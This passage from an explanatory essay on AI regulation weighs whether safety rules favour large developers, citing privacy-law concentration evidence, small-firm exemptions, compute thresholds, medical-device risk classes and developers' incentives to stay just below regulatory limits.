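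No study appears to have measured how California's SB 53 or the EU's duties for general-purpose models affect frontier development. Companies also haven't yet had to meet the EU's requirements for high-risk uses, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. The most visible delays that year, such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, followed the companies' own safety problems. Any estimate of how much AI regulation holds back innovation is therefore an extrapolation from other industries.

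### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

A related complaint is that safety rules hurt newcomers and enrich the leading companies. AI Central, a blog critical of the largest developers, argues that the six signatories of the White House Accord already had the safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight it describes, so signing required almost nothing new of them. If Congress later made the Accord law, in the blog's view, the signatories would have written the rules and complied with them in advance, while smaller companies and open-weight developers would have to build these safeguards from scratch. According to the blog, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has also described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

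The privacy law provides some evidence for this worry. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 websites with services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

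Laws can avoid burdening small companies by exempting them, as the main American AI laws already do. If an audit in Illinois cost $2 million, a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold would pay 0.4 per cent of its revenue, and a start-up would pay nothing. By AI Central's own account, the signatories also asked for less in the Accord than they had publicly demanded, whereas a company trying to burden its competitors would presumably have asked for more.

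A rule can also be good even if some of its supporters have selfish motives. The economist Bruce Yandle made the point in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Both groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The bootleggers' profits don't show whether the laws were good, but they are a reason to look carefully at who wrote the details.

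Voluntary commitments could also favor large companies over newcomers. In Han and colleagues' model, a newcomer can avoid rules designed by its larger rivals by refusing to sign. But it would then lose the benefits that might persuade developers to join, such as government contracts, so the terms of the agreement could still keep newcomers out of the market. Letting smaller companies and independent experts help write the terms would reduce this danger, as would charging fees in proportion to revenue.

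### Rules that apply only above a threshold

A law could avoid over-regulation by requiring precautions only when the risk is high enough. If the harm to outsiders is 100, a common rule that applied only at risks of 0.15 or more would protect the public where voluntary commitments don't, and would leave developers free to take smaller risks.

The regulator would have to measure the risk, and it would sometimes get it wrong. This uncertainty is an argument against regulation only if the potential harm to outsiders is small. By the figures in the first table, requiring precautions when the risk is 0.10 causes a loss of about 8 per developer, while failing to require them when it is 0.25 causes a loss of about 18. A regulator that thought these two risks equally likely should therefore require precautions. If disasters harmed no outsiders, it should not require them, because two developers would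 then earn more by skipping safety at either level of risk.

Existing AI laws use computing power as a rough substitute for measuring risk directly. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's threshold is ten times higher. Computing power is easy to measure before a model is finished, but a small model trained on dangerous biological data could be riskier than a large one that writes advertisements.

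A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. If the law instead covered models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year. That would spare most developers, but a dangerous model could escape regulation because another developer had trained a much larger one.

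Medical device regulation shows how rules can follow risk more closely. The US Food and Drug Administration sorts devices into three classes, with the strictest requirements for the most dangerous, and sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. In *Regulating the Innovators* (2023), Parker Rogers found that such moves led to more and better new devices, especially from small and inexperienced companies. Serious injuries and deaths from faulty devices didn't measurably increase, and for some types they fell, possibly because lighter regulation exposed manufacturers to more lawsuits. This is good evidence that a regulator can relax rules that have become too strict, at least where it has years of injury records and injured people can sue.

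AI regulators have no comparable records for catastrophic risks, so they would have to rely on tests of what models can do. Any threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it, as French companies do by stopping at 49 employees. A developer could train a model with slightly less computing power than the limit, or test it less thoroughly to avoid revealing dangerous abilities. Less thorough testing is harder to detect, which is a good reason to have someone other than the developer run the tests.
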